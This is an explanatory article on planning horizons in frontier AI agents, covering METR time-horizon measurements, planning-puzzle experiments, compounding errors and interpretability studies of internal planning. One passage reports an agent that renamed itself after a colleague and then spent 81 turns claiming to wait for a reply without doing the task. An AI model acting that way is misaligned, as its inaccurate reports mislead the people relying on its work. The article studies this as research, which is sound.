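# Long-term planning in frontier AI systems compared with human performance on multi-hour tasks

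## What a planning horizon is and how it can be measured

Planning is choosing a sequence of actions in advance based on their expected results, and a planning horizon is how far ahead the plan extends. AI researchers apply the idea to language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as Claude and ChatGPT. These assistants at first answered one question at a time, but developers now give them jobs with hundreds of steps. Researchers want to know how long and complex a job a model can complete without help, and how its performance compares with that of a skilled person who has hours or days for the same work.

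The most widely quoted figures come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models have about a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. This estimate applies to tasks, mostly in software, whose answers a program can check. Models are weaker at work that depends on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found that none of the evaluations models designed for them were useful, although within a year the newest models had improved from clearly below the staff's standard to borderline above it.

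### From chat model to agent

A language model takes in text and produces more text, one short fragment (a token) at a time. It can write a fix for a broken program, but on its own it cannot run the program to check whether the fix works. An agent can, because it is a language model run in a loop with tools, such as a command line, that let it act, see the result and act again. The software around the model, called the scaffold or, by many engineers, the harness, gives the model its tools, passes its commands to the computer, manages its memory and runs the loop.

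Suppose a web shop charges some customers a cent too much, and its owner asks an agent to fix the fault. The first turn of the loop begins when the scaffold sends the model the request and a description of the available tools. The model writes some reasoning, known as its chain of thought, noting that the error looks like a rounding problem and that the project's automatic tests may help locate it. It then writes a command to run those tests. The turn ends when the scaffold runs the command and adds the output to the model's input. The output shows that three tests failed, all on discounted orders.

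Over the next few turns, the model opens the discount code, finds that the program rounds the price before subtracting the discount, edits the file and reruns the tests. The three tests now pass, but two invoice tests start failing because years ago somebody added a correction to the invoices to cancel out the rounding error. The agent has to continue, and what it does next depends on what it changed and why. The loop ends when the model reports that it has finished or reaches a limit on time or tokens.

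All this text has to fit into the model's context window, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. When a long job overflows the window, the scaffold has to summarize the earlier turns or keep notes in files. If a summary omits the reason for an edit at turn 12, the agent may undo that edit at turn 90. *The Horizon Gap*, a survey of 1,547 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), distinguishes having a large window from being able to do long jobs. An agent with a small window can get through a long task if the scaffold summarizes heavily, and a model with a huge window may start every session with no memory of the previous one.

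### Planning and execution

In the shop example, planning means deciding to run the tests before changing anything and then to trace the price from the discount to the invoice. Execution means carrying out the steps correctly once it is clear what to do, which here involves making the edit without a slip and running the right tests afterwards. The tests can fail because of one mistyped file name, even if the plan was sound, or because a bad plan led to a flawless edit of the wrong file. Anyone who looks only at the final result cannot tell which happened.

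To find where a run went wrong, someone has to read its whole record. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analyzed 95 failed runs this way, most of them by teams of agents answering research questions. The fault arose while the agents were deliberating in 24 runs and while they were carrying out an operation in 34. In the other 37 it arose at other points, for instance when the task was being set up or when an agent misread a result. Faults typically arose within the first fifth of the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, but in most of those cases no agent acted on it.

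These counts need careful interpretation because an AI model, Anthropic's Claude, did the labeling, and because a collection made up only of failures cannot show how often agents plan badly in general. The boundary between the two categories is also less clear than the split of 24 and 34 suggests. Wang and colleagues judged that in 56 of the runs, the fault was in a plan or policy that the agent would have repeated if returned to an earlier point. Many errors that surfaced during execution therefore came from bad choices about what to do.

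### Four things called a horizon

Much of the confusion about long-term planning in AI comes from the word "horizon", which people use for at least four quantities.

One measure of a planning horizon is the number of dependent steps in a task. Chen and colleagues define a task's horizon as the number of decisions, actions or exchanges with the environment needed, one after another, to complete it. This number doesn't depend on who attempts the task. The number of steps an agent takes can be very different, and a long log is often a sign that the agent had trouble. Wang and colleagues note that repeated failures can turn a twenty-operation task into one of eighty.

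Another measure is human time, which is how long a skilled person takes to complete the task, whether measured or estimated. A separate measure is the agent's wall-clock running time. Agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks the agents complete, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write a piece of code in one go, and they have less to look up. METR doesn't publish exact running times because they vary greatly with the company serving the model and the set-up.

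The last type of planning horizon is the goal horizon, which is how far in the future a system's intended outcomes lie. It matters mostly for safety, and it can be long even when the task is short.

Suppose the agent repairs the web shop in 20 minutes (the running time), and a programmer new to the code would have needed four hours (the human time). The agent may have issued 60 commands, of which perhaps 15 made sense only in light of an earlier result, so the chain of dependent steps is about 15 long. The goal horizon ends when the tests pass. Each of these measures can change without the others. If the tests took an hour to run, the agent would be busy all day, but the job would be no harder to think through. An email meant to keep a client from leaving next spring might take a person ten minutes to write, though its goal is months away.

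Running time can be a poor measure of what an agent has done, as in a real run from a simulated software company that Wang and colleagues describe in detail. The agent had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some code was stored, then copy the code and start a server. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. It never copied the code. The run lasted 22 minutes, about as long as the imagined shop repair, and took 98 actions, many more than the repair.

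Long-horizon tests also differ in what makes them long. In Vending-Bench, where an agent manages a simulated vending business, runs exceed 20 million tokens, although each decision is simple. RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, instead sets a clock-time budget of up to eight hours. Both are called "long-horizon", but a good score on one is weak evidence about performance on the other.

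### What makes a task long

When METR measures tasks by human time, it counts a thousand one-hour math problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them up and finish within the hour. It treats finding one fact in ten million words of text the same way. Otherwise, human time would seem the easiest of the four measures to inflate, since a model could get credit for a long task by solving many short ones. METR's typical long task is debugging a complicated system, "where each fix reveals new problems" that make sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

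The shop repair is a small example of this. The invoice failures did not exist until the discount code was right, so nobody could have started on them at nine o'clock, and ten programmers would not have finished in 24 minutes. In a METR (2026) note on the measure's limits, a main contributor to the original time-horizon paper describes the quantity as the amount of "serial human labor" that an AI can replace. An agent that sorts a million documents overnight has done useful work, but it has not shown a long horizon in this sense.

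The rule is clear for work that takes an afternoon but harder to apply to longer jobs. Most projects that last months involve several people, who divide the work where they can and coordinate how the parts fit together. METR's tasks are all self-contained, and as of January 2026 none involved interaction with a human. The tests do not show whether a future model with a three-year horizon would match a person who gets regular feedback from a manager or one who does the entire job alone, a question raised in the same note.

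The time a task takes a human is also a rough proxy for the number of dependent steps it involves. A person may spend four hours making forty small discoveries or working on one difficult equation. A model could be good at one kind of task and poor at the other, but measuring by human time would assign both the same length.

### The 50% time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a METR paper, introduced the 50% time horizon, the measure that most of the public debate relies on. A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that the model is predicted to complete half the time. METR hires skilled people to attempt a set of tasks and times them, has an agent attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of the agent's success against the human times. The horizon is the task length at which that curve crosses 50%.

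The hours in a two-hour horizon measure how long a task takes a person, not how long the agent works. An agent with that horizon can have a chance of success well above or below 50% on individual two-hour tasks. GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025, had a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results across attempts on the rest. The person in the comparison is someone like a new hire or a freelancer, who knows the trade but has never seen the project. An employee who has worked with the same code for years might need far less than two hours on the same task.

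A model's horizon also depends on the kind of work. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of roughly two hours on METR's tasks, which are mostly software, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR puts the same model's horizon at about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

It is less clear how much the result depends on the scaffold. Chen and colleagues argue that the scaffold often limits the length of task an agent can finish more than the model does. The best controlled comparison among these sources shows a smaller effect. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) compares five models on the same tasks under its old and new software platforms. OpenAI's o3 had a time horizon of 94 minutes on the old platform and 78 on the new, which METR took as reasonable evidence that the model was somewhat sensitive to its scaffold. Only one other model did significantly better on the old platform, and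 on a larger set of tasks o3's two results were 116 and 119 minutes. Both platforms worked adequately, though, and a bad scaffold could presumably shorten a model's time horizon by more.

Removing the written reasoning seems to matter much more. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the 50% horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra without a chain of thought at probably 15 to 40 minutes. That estimate comes from a different set of tasks than METR's 27-hour figure, and the model had nearly saturated them. METR's agents also have tools and many chances to correct themselves, so the ratio of the two figures doesn't measure the effect of written reasoning alone. Still, the gap is wide enough to suggest that much of the reasoning on long tasks happens in text that people can read.

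### The kinds of evidence

A time horizon combines planning, execution and error detection in one number, and it is measured on tasks that a program can grade. Results can differ on work outside the test suite. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models do worse on jobs its own employees give them than on the easier, more checkable tasks in METR's original suite. Researchers have therefore studied long-term planning in several ways, each suited to a different question.

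- Puzzle experiments use problems with fixed rules and known solutions. Does a model fail because it cannot find the plan, or because it slips while carrying it out?
- Studies of a model's inner workings look at the computation behind the text. Does the model settle on a destination before it writes the words that lead there?
- In contests under equal time, people and agents get the same task and the same number of hours. Who gets further, and does the lead change hands as the hours go by?
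- Task suites timed on people cover a wide range of lengths. How does success fall as tasks grow longer, and how fast is the limit moving from one generation of models to the next?
- Very long projects run for days or weeks, well past what fits into a context window. Does the work still hang together at the end?
- Records of real work come from laboratories and companies that use agents every day. How often does an agent finish a job that somebody actually needed done, when the instructions are vague and no program can grade the result?

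## Experiments with planning puzzles and long chains of steps

Researchers can lengthen a puzzle while holding everything else fixed, which is rarely possible with real work. A program can check every move, and a generator can produce new instances that were not in any model's training data. Puzzles are therefore well suited to distinguishing planning failures from execution failures.

### Blocksworld and the planning competitions

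Blocksworld is a standard puzzle in research on automated planning. The solver has to rearrange stacks of blocks on a table into a given pattern, moving one uncovered block at a time. PlanBench, a widely used test of planning in language models, includes Blocksworld problems that have at most five blocks and can be solved in 16 or fewer steps.

Early results were poor. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 200 planning problems in a formal notation that specifies the objects, the allowed actions and the goal. It found a working plan for 28 of them when the prompt included a worked example, and for 11 when it did not. They also tried a version of Blocksworld with misleading names, in which "pickup" became "attack" and "unstack" became "feast". The rules stayed the same, so the new names would not affect a classical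 planner (a program that searches through possible sequences of actions). A language model that relied on what it had read about stacking blocks would do worse.

In those early evaluations, models failed almost completely when the names were changed. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) repeated the test with newer models and much harder problems. They generated 360 new tasks of eight kinds, modeled on the 2023 International Planning Competition, including Blocksworld tasks with up to 477 blocks. The models had no tools, and a validation program checked every plan. The classical planners used for comparison had 30 minutes per task. In a second round, the researchers replaced all the names with random strings.

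| System | Solved, normal names (of 360) | Solved, random names (of 360) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (classical planner) | 234 | 234 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| LAMA (classical planner) | 204 | 204 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |

Renaming still lowers performance, but much less for the best model. GPT-5 lost about a quarter of its solved tasks, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost about 6%. Gemini's chain of thought shows that, despite the new names, it regularly recognized four of the eight kinds of puzzle from their structure, including Blocksworld, and never recognized the other four. Recognizing them seems to have made little difference, since it lost seven tasks in each group.

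The totals don't show how much results varied between puzzles. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved all 45 tasks in Spanner, a puzzle with a repetitive solution, while the best classical planner solved 38. In Rovers, it solved 16 tasks and the best planner solved 34. In Blocksworld, it often unstacked everything onto the table and rebuilt the pattern from scratch. This counted because any valid plan did, but it requires a reliable procedure more than foresight. Classical planners are still clearly better at finding the shortest plan, and they often need only seconds on a single processor. Corrêa and colleagues did not test people, so their results don't show how a skilled person would do.

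Even so, plans of several hundred valid steps are strong evidence that language models can plan. Newer models than these have also since been released.

### Apple's puzzles and the replies

A few months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Apple, had reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. It tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The models had to solve four puzzles in text, without tools.

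The Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks. The solver must move the stack from the first peg to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. To free the largest disk, the solver must move all the others out of the way and later move them back on top, so each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one. A tower of *n* disks takes 2^*n* − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten. In Checker Jumping, two rows of checkers must swap places. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. The fourth puzzle is Blocksworld.

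Accuracy declined as the puzzles grew and then dropped to almost zero. In the Tower of Hanoi, this began at seven or eight disks. Near that point, the models also started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed general problem-solving skills for planning.

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), the best-known reply, appeared within days and was written largely by Anthropic's Claude Opus. It argued that the results were artifacts of the experimental design. Some of its objections are stronger than others.

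Lawsen's objection about output length holds only for the tallest towers. At about ten tokens per move, an output limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for 12 or 13 disks. Eight disks take 255 moves, or about 2,550 tokens, so the limit cannot explain a collapse there. Lawsen concedes this but suggests that the models chose to stop early, citing a transcript in which one wrote "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". A model that stopped early would leave a correct but incomplete list, whereas Shojaee and colleagues found wrong moves, typically around move 40 of the 255. In a revised version of their paper, they dropped towers above 12 disks and still found the collapse.

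The objection about unsolvable puzzles is correct. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) explain that a boat with *k* seats can take any number of pairs across if *k* is at least four, and otherwise at most 2*k* − 1. The Apple experiments used three seats for the larger puzzles, so those with six or more pairs were impossible, and the models scored zero on them. The revised paper leaves those cases out, explaining that the "puzzle dynamics shift considerably" there.

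The models also mostly failed at the smaller River Crossing puzzles, even though three pairs with a two-seat boat can cross in only 11 moves. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could write about 100 correct Hanoi moves in a row but went wrong after about four in River Crossing, so the length of the solution can't be the reason. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that few such puzzles appeared in the models' training data. If the study contains evidence of a real planning failure, it is in the results on these short puzzles.

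Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks, instead of a list of the 32,767 moves. They nearly always succeeded, though there were few trials. This shows that the models knew the method, but not that they could have worked it out, because the Tower of Hanoi is a textbook programming exercise. Shojaee and colleagues answered that letting a model use code defeats the purpose, like letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. That objection is fair if the question is what a model can do in its own text, but it matters less for agents, which would normally write the program.

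In a less-noticed result from the Apple study, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same point even when the prompt included the solution method and they only had to follow it. If they had failed because they lacked a plan, giving them one should have helped. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found the same thing with Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek-R1 on a ten-disk tower. They labeled the disks at random to rule out memorized solutions and supplied an explicit rule for every move, but accuracy still fell as they asked for more moves. At least in the Tower of Hanoi, the models seem to have trouble executing a plan rather than finding one.

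### How small errors add up

Execution can fail on long tasks even if every step is easy. Suppose a model gets each step right with probability *p*, one mistake ruins the task, and mistakes are independent of each other. The chance of getting two steps right is *p* × *p*, and the chance of getting *n* steps right is *p*^*n*. To find how many steps a model can do at a chosen success rate *s*, set *p*^*n* = *s* and take logarithms of both sides. This gives *n* ln *p* = ln *s*, so

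*n* = ln *s* / ln *p*.

A model's step horizon is the number of steps it can complete in a row at a given success rate. At a success rate of 50%, a model that is 99% accurate per step has a horizon of about 69 steps, because ln 0.5 / ln 0.99 = −0.693 / −0.01005 ≈ 69.

| Accuracy per step | Steps at 50% success | Steps at 80% success | Steps at 99% success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
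| 99.9% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* that small gains in per-step accuracy can greatly extend the length of task a system can complete. Raising accuracy from 99% to 99.9% barely changes the score on a test of single steps, but it makes the achievable task length ten times longer. Required reliability also matters. At a fixed per-step accuracy, the task length a system can complete 99% of the time is only about one seventieth of the length it can complete 50% of the time. A related model of task length assumes a constant failure rate per minute of human time instead of per step.

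The formula assumes that a model never repairs a mistake and that it is as accurate at step 500 as at step 1. Sinha and colleagues tested the assumption of constant accuracy by removing planning from the task. They gave each model a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. In every turn, the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Each word determined the next step, and the dictionary contained all the knowledge the model needed.

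Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time when they answered directly, without a chain of thought. Yet the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. If its accuracy per step had been constant, it would have to be about 95.5% for *p*^*n* to fall that fast. Its accuracy at the start was well above that, so it must have dropped along the way.

### Errors that lead to more errors

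The drop could come from the length of the text or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers. With an error-free history, the largest models they tried were still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers the history contained, the more often the models got turn 100 wrong. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. Language models are trained to continue text plausibly, and another wrong sum is a plausible continuation of a list of wrong sums. Larger models handled long histories better, but their own errors still made them less accurate.

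Altering a model's earlier answers is a useful test because the pattern of failures alone is ambiguous. As Serval (2026) points out in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, a constant error rate also makes the share of flawless runs shrink with every step. Serval had a small model, Qwen3-8B, process a ledger of 400 records and number each one. Without interference, it never miscounted in 8,000 steps. When Serval added ten to the number in one of its past answers, the model continued counting from the wrong figure in 20 out of 20 runs. A reminder of the true count before each message returned the model to the correct count within two steps.

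The model lost count in all 20 runs when a block of irrelevant text came before each record. It also lost count when the extra text was a list of codes it had already seen, which Serval had included to help. These results come from one small model that wrote no reasoning, so they may not apply to larger ones. Still, anyone building a scaffold that feeds notes and summaries back to an agent has reason to test whether they help.

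Qwen3 models that wrote a chain of thought before each answer were as accurate at turn 100 after a history full of errors as after a clean one. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct results, may have weakened the models' tendency to continue whatever came before. Or reasoning may have let the models work out each turn afresh, since the chains of thought did not refer to earlier answers. Removing old turns from the history also helped models that do not reason, which fits the second explanation. Telling a model to check its work did not stop earlier errors from lowering its accuracy.

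Reasoning also let models complete far more steps in a single turn. Without a chain of thought, even very large models failed to add more than about six numbers at once. With reasoning, and at a success rate of 80%, GPT-5 completed 2,176 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. These models date from 2025, and the test is fairly easy because a model can add the numbers in any order.

Raju and Netrapalli ran three reasoning models on eight kinds of repetitive task, using about 200,000 prompts, and found that even for these models the formula for independent errors, *p*^*n*, fitted the results badly. In their account, small inaccuracies build up as a model reads through many similar tokens, and an answer goes wrong when the total crosses a threshold. The parameter *r* represents the noise, and *q* represents the number of directions in which an answer can plausibly go wrong. When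 *q* is 2, the predicted accuracy on a task of length *c* is 1 − exp(−1/(*rc*²)).

The two formulas give different forecasts for a model that succeeds half the time at 100 steps. Under *p*^*n*, it should succeed about 71% of the time at 50 steps and 25% at 200. Under the threshold formula, the figures are 94% and 16%, because success stays high for longer and then drops more steeply. Someone who measured 94% at 50 steps and extrapolated with *p*^*n* would expect the model to succeed half the time at roughly 540 steps, more than five times the actual length. However, the threshold formula did not fit Gemini 2.5 Pro's results on plain addition until the prompt prescribed a method, perhaps because the model had been switching between methods.

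### A million moves without an error

If long histories cause errors, one remedy is to remove the history. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) took this approach in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system, MAKER, completed a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model that does not write long reasoning.

MAKER made a separate request to the model for every move. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position of the disks and the previous move, and the model was to return one move and the resulting position. The software passed both to the next request and discarded the rest of the response.

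It also asked for every move several times and accepted an answer only once it was three votes ahead of any other. Suppose the model is right with probability *p* and, in the worst case, always makes the same mistake. The right answer then gets *k* votes ahead first with probability *p*^*k* / (*p*^*k* + (1 − *p*)^*k*). At an error rate of one in a thousand, a lead of three cuts the chance of a wrong move to about one in a billion, so a million moves have about a 99.9% chance of containing no error. Without voting, the same model would make about a thousand mistakes.

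Voting works only if the mistakes differ from one request to the next. MAKER therefore discarded any answer that was badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens, because the researchers had found that such answers often came from confused reasoning. This reduced the number of moves on which the model repeatedly gave wrong answers, though one move still took 18 rounds of voting.

The run showed that an unreliable model can be part of a very reliable process. It did not show planning over a million steps, because the researchers supplied the strategy and decided what counted as a step, and no request required the model to look more than one move ahead. Meyerson and colleagues explicitly distinguish execution from "insights", meaning coming up with ideas and plans, and leave insights largely to future work.

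The method can also fail on puzzles far shorter than a million moves. In *LEAD*, Pushkin and Abbé (2026) tried one request per move, with the same kind of voting, on Checker Jumping. OpenAI's o4-mini could not get past 11 checkers a side, a puzzle of 143 moves. It handled most moves well, but on a few it was wrong more than half the time, and for those moves extra votes make the wrong answer more likely to win. Different models had trouble with largely different moves.

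Restoring some of the context that MAKER removes improved the results. When the votes disagreed, Pushkin and Abbé had the model write out the next eight moves, starting from both the current position and the one before it, and counted votes across these longer sequences. A wrong move often led to a contradiction a few moves later, which gave the model a chance to correct it. With this change, o4-mini reached 13 checkers a side, or 195 moves. The prompt still contained the strategy, so even here looking ahead helped the model catch mistakes in carrying out a known plan.

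### Beyond the puzzle

Current models still do worse as the chain gets longer, including on tasks less artificial than these. *ExeWorldBench* (2026) tests models on writing code for 3D scenes in which one event has to cause the next. In the Claude Code scaffold, the scores of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 on one group of tasks were about a fifth as high at 13 steps as on short sequences. GPT-6 Astra held up best in another scaffold, OpenAI's Codex CLI.

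GPT-5 could carry out 2,176 additions and had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, but no formula converts such step counts into hours of work. Sinha and colleagues describe progress on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world tasks. In some ways puzzles are harder than real work. One illegal move spoils a Tower of Hanoi solution, whereas an agent repairing a web shop can rerun the tests and fix what it broke. In other ways puzzles are easier, because the prompt contains the rules, the goal and the complete starting position, and nothing like the shop's old invoice correction turns up halfway through.

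Much of the planning in open-ended work consists of choosing between reasonable options whose consequences show up only later. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested this by showing models points in long tasks where the work could proceed in different ways and asking which was better. On average, the models chose less accurately when the consequences lay further ahead. More reasoning made almost no difference, although it had helped greatly with the running sums. Moving from the lowest to the highest reasoning setting lowered the accuracy of GPT-5.6 Sol by 0.2 percentage points and raised that of the related GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.2. Both models reasoned longest over the choices they got wrong most often, for which the deciding evidence apparently emerged only in later work.

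## Signs of planning inside the model

The puzzle experiments measure a model's planning by its moves and the reasoning it writes, so they do not show whether anything like a plan exists before the model puts it into words. Researchers in interpretability, the study of the computations inside AI models, have looked for such a plan directly.

It isn't obvious that language models plan ahead, because they write one token at a time and developers begin their training by having them predict the next token in existing text. A model might do that well without computing anything about how a sentence will end. But information about a later word can help a model choose the next one. For example, choosing reliably between "a" and "an" requires some idea of the word that follows. A model can store such information in its activations, which are long lists of numbers that it computes for each token and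 can use when it processes later tokens.

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (2025) describes two ways a model could write the second line of a rhyming couplet. It can improvise, writing word by word and looking for a rhyme only when it reaches the last position, or it can plan, picking the rhyme first and writing toward it. Both methods could produce the same line, so a reader can't tell from the poem which one the model used.

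### What would count as evidence

Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to predict a later word from a model's current activations. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) argue in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a successful probe is not enough to show planning. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, a probe could probably predict many of the coming numbers, yet the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

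Hanna and Ameisen instead set two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a word causes the model to write that word some tokens later. In backward planning, the same representation also shapes the words in between, so that the planned word fits when it comes. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas", and removing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin". That would be forward planning but not backward planning, because the word "is" would come next whatever the capital was. To test either condition, an experimenter has to alter the representation and see whether the output changes.

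Some of the clearest early results came from networks that play games. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied the network inside Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program. In positions with a single best line of play, a probe could predict the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. Altering the activations on the squares of certain future moves also had an unusually large effect on the network's current move. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) found similar internal plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets without getting them stuck, and showed that changing the plans changed the network's actions. These networks were trained only on games, where looking ahead helps them win, and training on text might not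 reward it in the same way.

### The rhyming couplet

The best-known evidence from a language model comes from Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model released in 2024. Because a single neuron in such a model often responds to several unrelated things, the researchers built an approximate copy of parts of the model from 30 million "features", many of which respond to one recognizable thing, such as a word or a sound. They then traced which features contributed to each word of the output. Since the copy is imperfect, they treated each trace as a hypothesis and tested it by strengthening or weakening features in the real model.

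Researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it added "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for the rhyming sound became active on the word "it". At the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, these activated features for two candidate words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then helped produce the final word. The researchers had expected the model to improvise, with features for the rhyme and the meaning coming together at the last word.

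To check this, the researchers weakened the "rabbit" and "habit" features and strengthened a feature for "green", which they had found in a different poem. They made this change at one token after another and measured how likely the model was to end the line differently. The change had an effect only at the line break. If the "green" feature only made the model more likely to write "green", strengthening it should have worked at least as well closer to the end of the line.

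The planned word also affected the words before it, an example of what Hanna and Ameisen call backward planning. The "rabbit" features contributed to the choice of "like" through features that are active before comparisons. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit", the model switched to a transition that suited "habit".

The researchers then injected "rabbit" or "green" into a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. One poem began with a line about the moon's gentle light, and the model had originally rhymed "light" with "night". With "rabbit" injected, it wrote "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

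The 70% figure measures how often the intervention worked, not how often the model plans. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the others, either their tools missed the features or the model improvised. Their method satisfactorily explained about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published those successes. The experiment is good evidence that a language model can plan the end of a line, but weak evidence about how often one does.

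### Repeating the test in other models

Studies published in 2026 have also looked for planning in models whose internals anyone can inspect, with mixed results. Hanna and Ameisen used Alibaba's Qwen-3 models, which range from 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). They first tested whether the models plan one word ahead. A model asked to continue "Someone who handles financial records is" should write "an" only if it has already settled on "accountant".

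Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably wrote "an" where it was needed, and the two smallest always wrote "a". Switching off the features for the planned word made successful models worse at these cases. Multiplying the features' strength by five made failing models much better, while boosting random features did not help. Some mid-sized models could work out that one dog was left but didn't use that result to choose the verb, and wrote "there are".

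Couplets were harder. Hanna and Ameisen weakened the features for the original rhyme at the end of the first line and strengthened those for another sound. The larger models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, compared with about 60% for rhymes without interference, so they did plan forward. To test for backward planning, the researchers removed the last word from the original and altered lines and had the model complete them while still steered toward the new rhyme. If it had been writing toward that rhyme, the altered lines should have been easier to complete, but it did about equally well with both, so the test found no sign of backward planning.

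The Qwen models seem to begin the second line with little information about how it will end, and to retrieve the rhyming sound near the end. There were exceptions over short distances. In some poems, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night", and strengthening such features in ordinary prose could make the model write the whole phrase.

In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui (2026) tested the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. In all three families, a probe could read the upcoming rhyme from the activations at the line break, and more clearly in larger models. But when the researchers replaced those activations, they found that only Gemma-3-27B depended on them. *What's the plan?* (2026), by contrast, reports that steering can change the rhyme, or the answer to a question, across the models tested.

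These findings may conflict less than they appear to. Steering shows that a model can use a rhyme supplied in advance, but it adds a strong artificial signal, and Hanna and Ameisen amplified the new rhyme features sevenfold. Ma and Rui used activation patching, which swaps in activations from another run of the model and comes closer to testing whether the model normally relies on the information in the activations being replaced. Perhaps many models can use a plan but seldom make one. However, these open models are small by current standards, and Hanna and Ameisen found that both kinds of planning increased with model size.

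### How much a model can do without writing

Tracing features is slow, and most outsiders cannot do it on the strongest models. A cruder approach is to prevent a model from writing any reasoning and see how hard a task it can still complete. This tests all unwritten reasoning, including recall and arithmetic, so it is a less specific measure of planning, but it gives a rough upper limit on how much planning the model could do without writing it down.

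In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt assembled 907 fairly easy competition math problems and required models to reply with just a number. Better-known competitions were unsuitable because Claude Opus 4.5 got 80 to 90% of their problems right regardless of difficulty, which suggests it had memorized them. On Greenblatt's set, it solved about half of the problems that it estimated would take a strong high-school competitor three to four minutes. One problem it got right was to count the ways to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs.

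Greenblatt also found that Opus 4.5 improved from 45% to 51% when he put meaningless text, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, between the problem and the answer. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect. The extra tokens contain no reasoning, but they give the model more positions at which to compute. The gain was equivalent to being able to solve problems about 1.3 times as long.

In *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues (2026) extended this to 14 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.5, and 43 sets of tasks in mathematics, coding, puzzles and other fields. They used prompts and restrictions on the output format to stop the models from reasoning in text, then estimated 50% time horizons with METR's method. Human completion times came from existing data or small trials where possible, and otherwise from estimates by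 Claude Opus 4.7.

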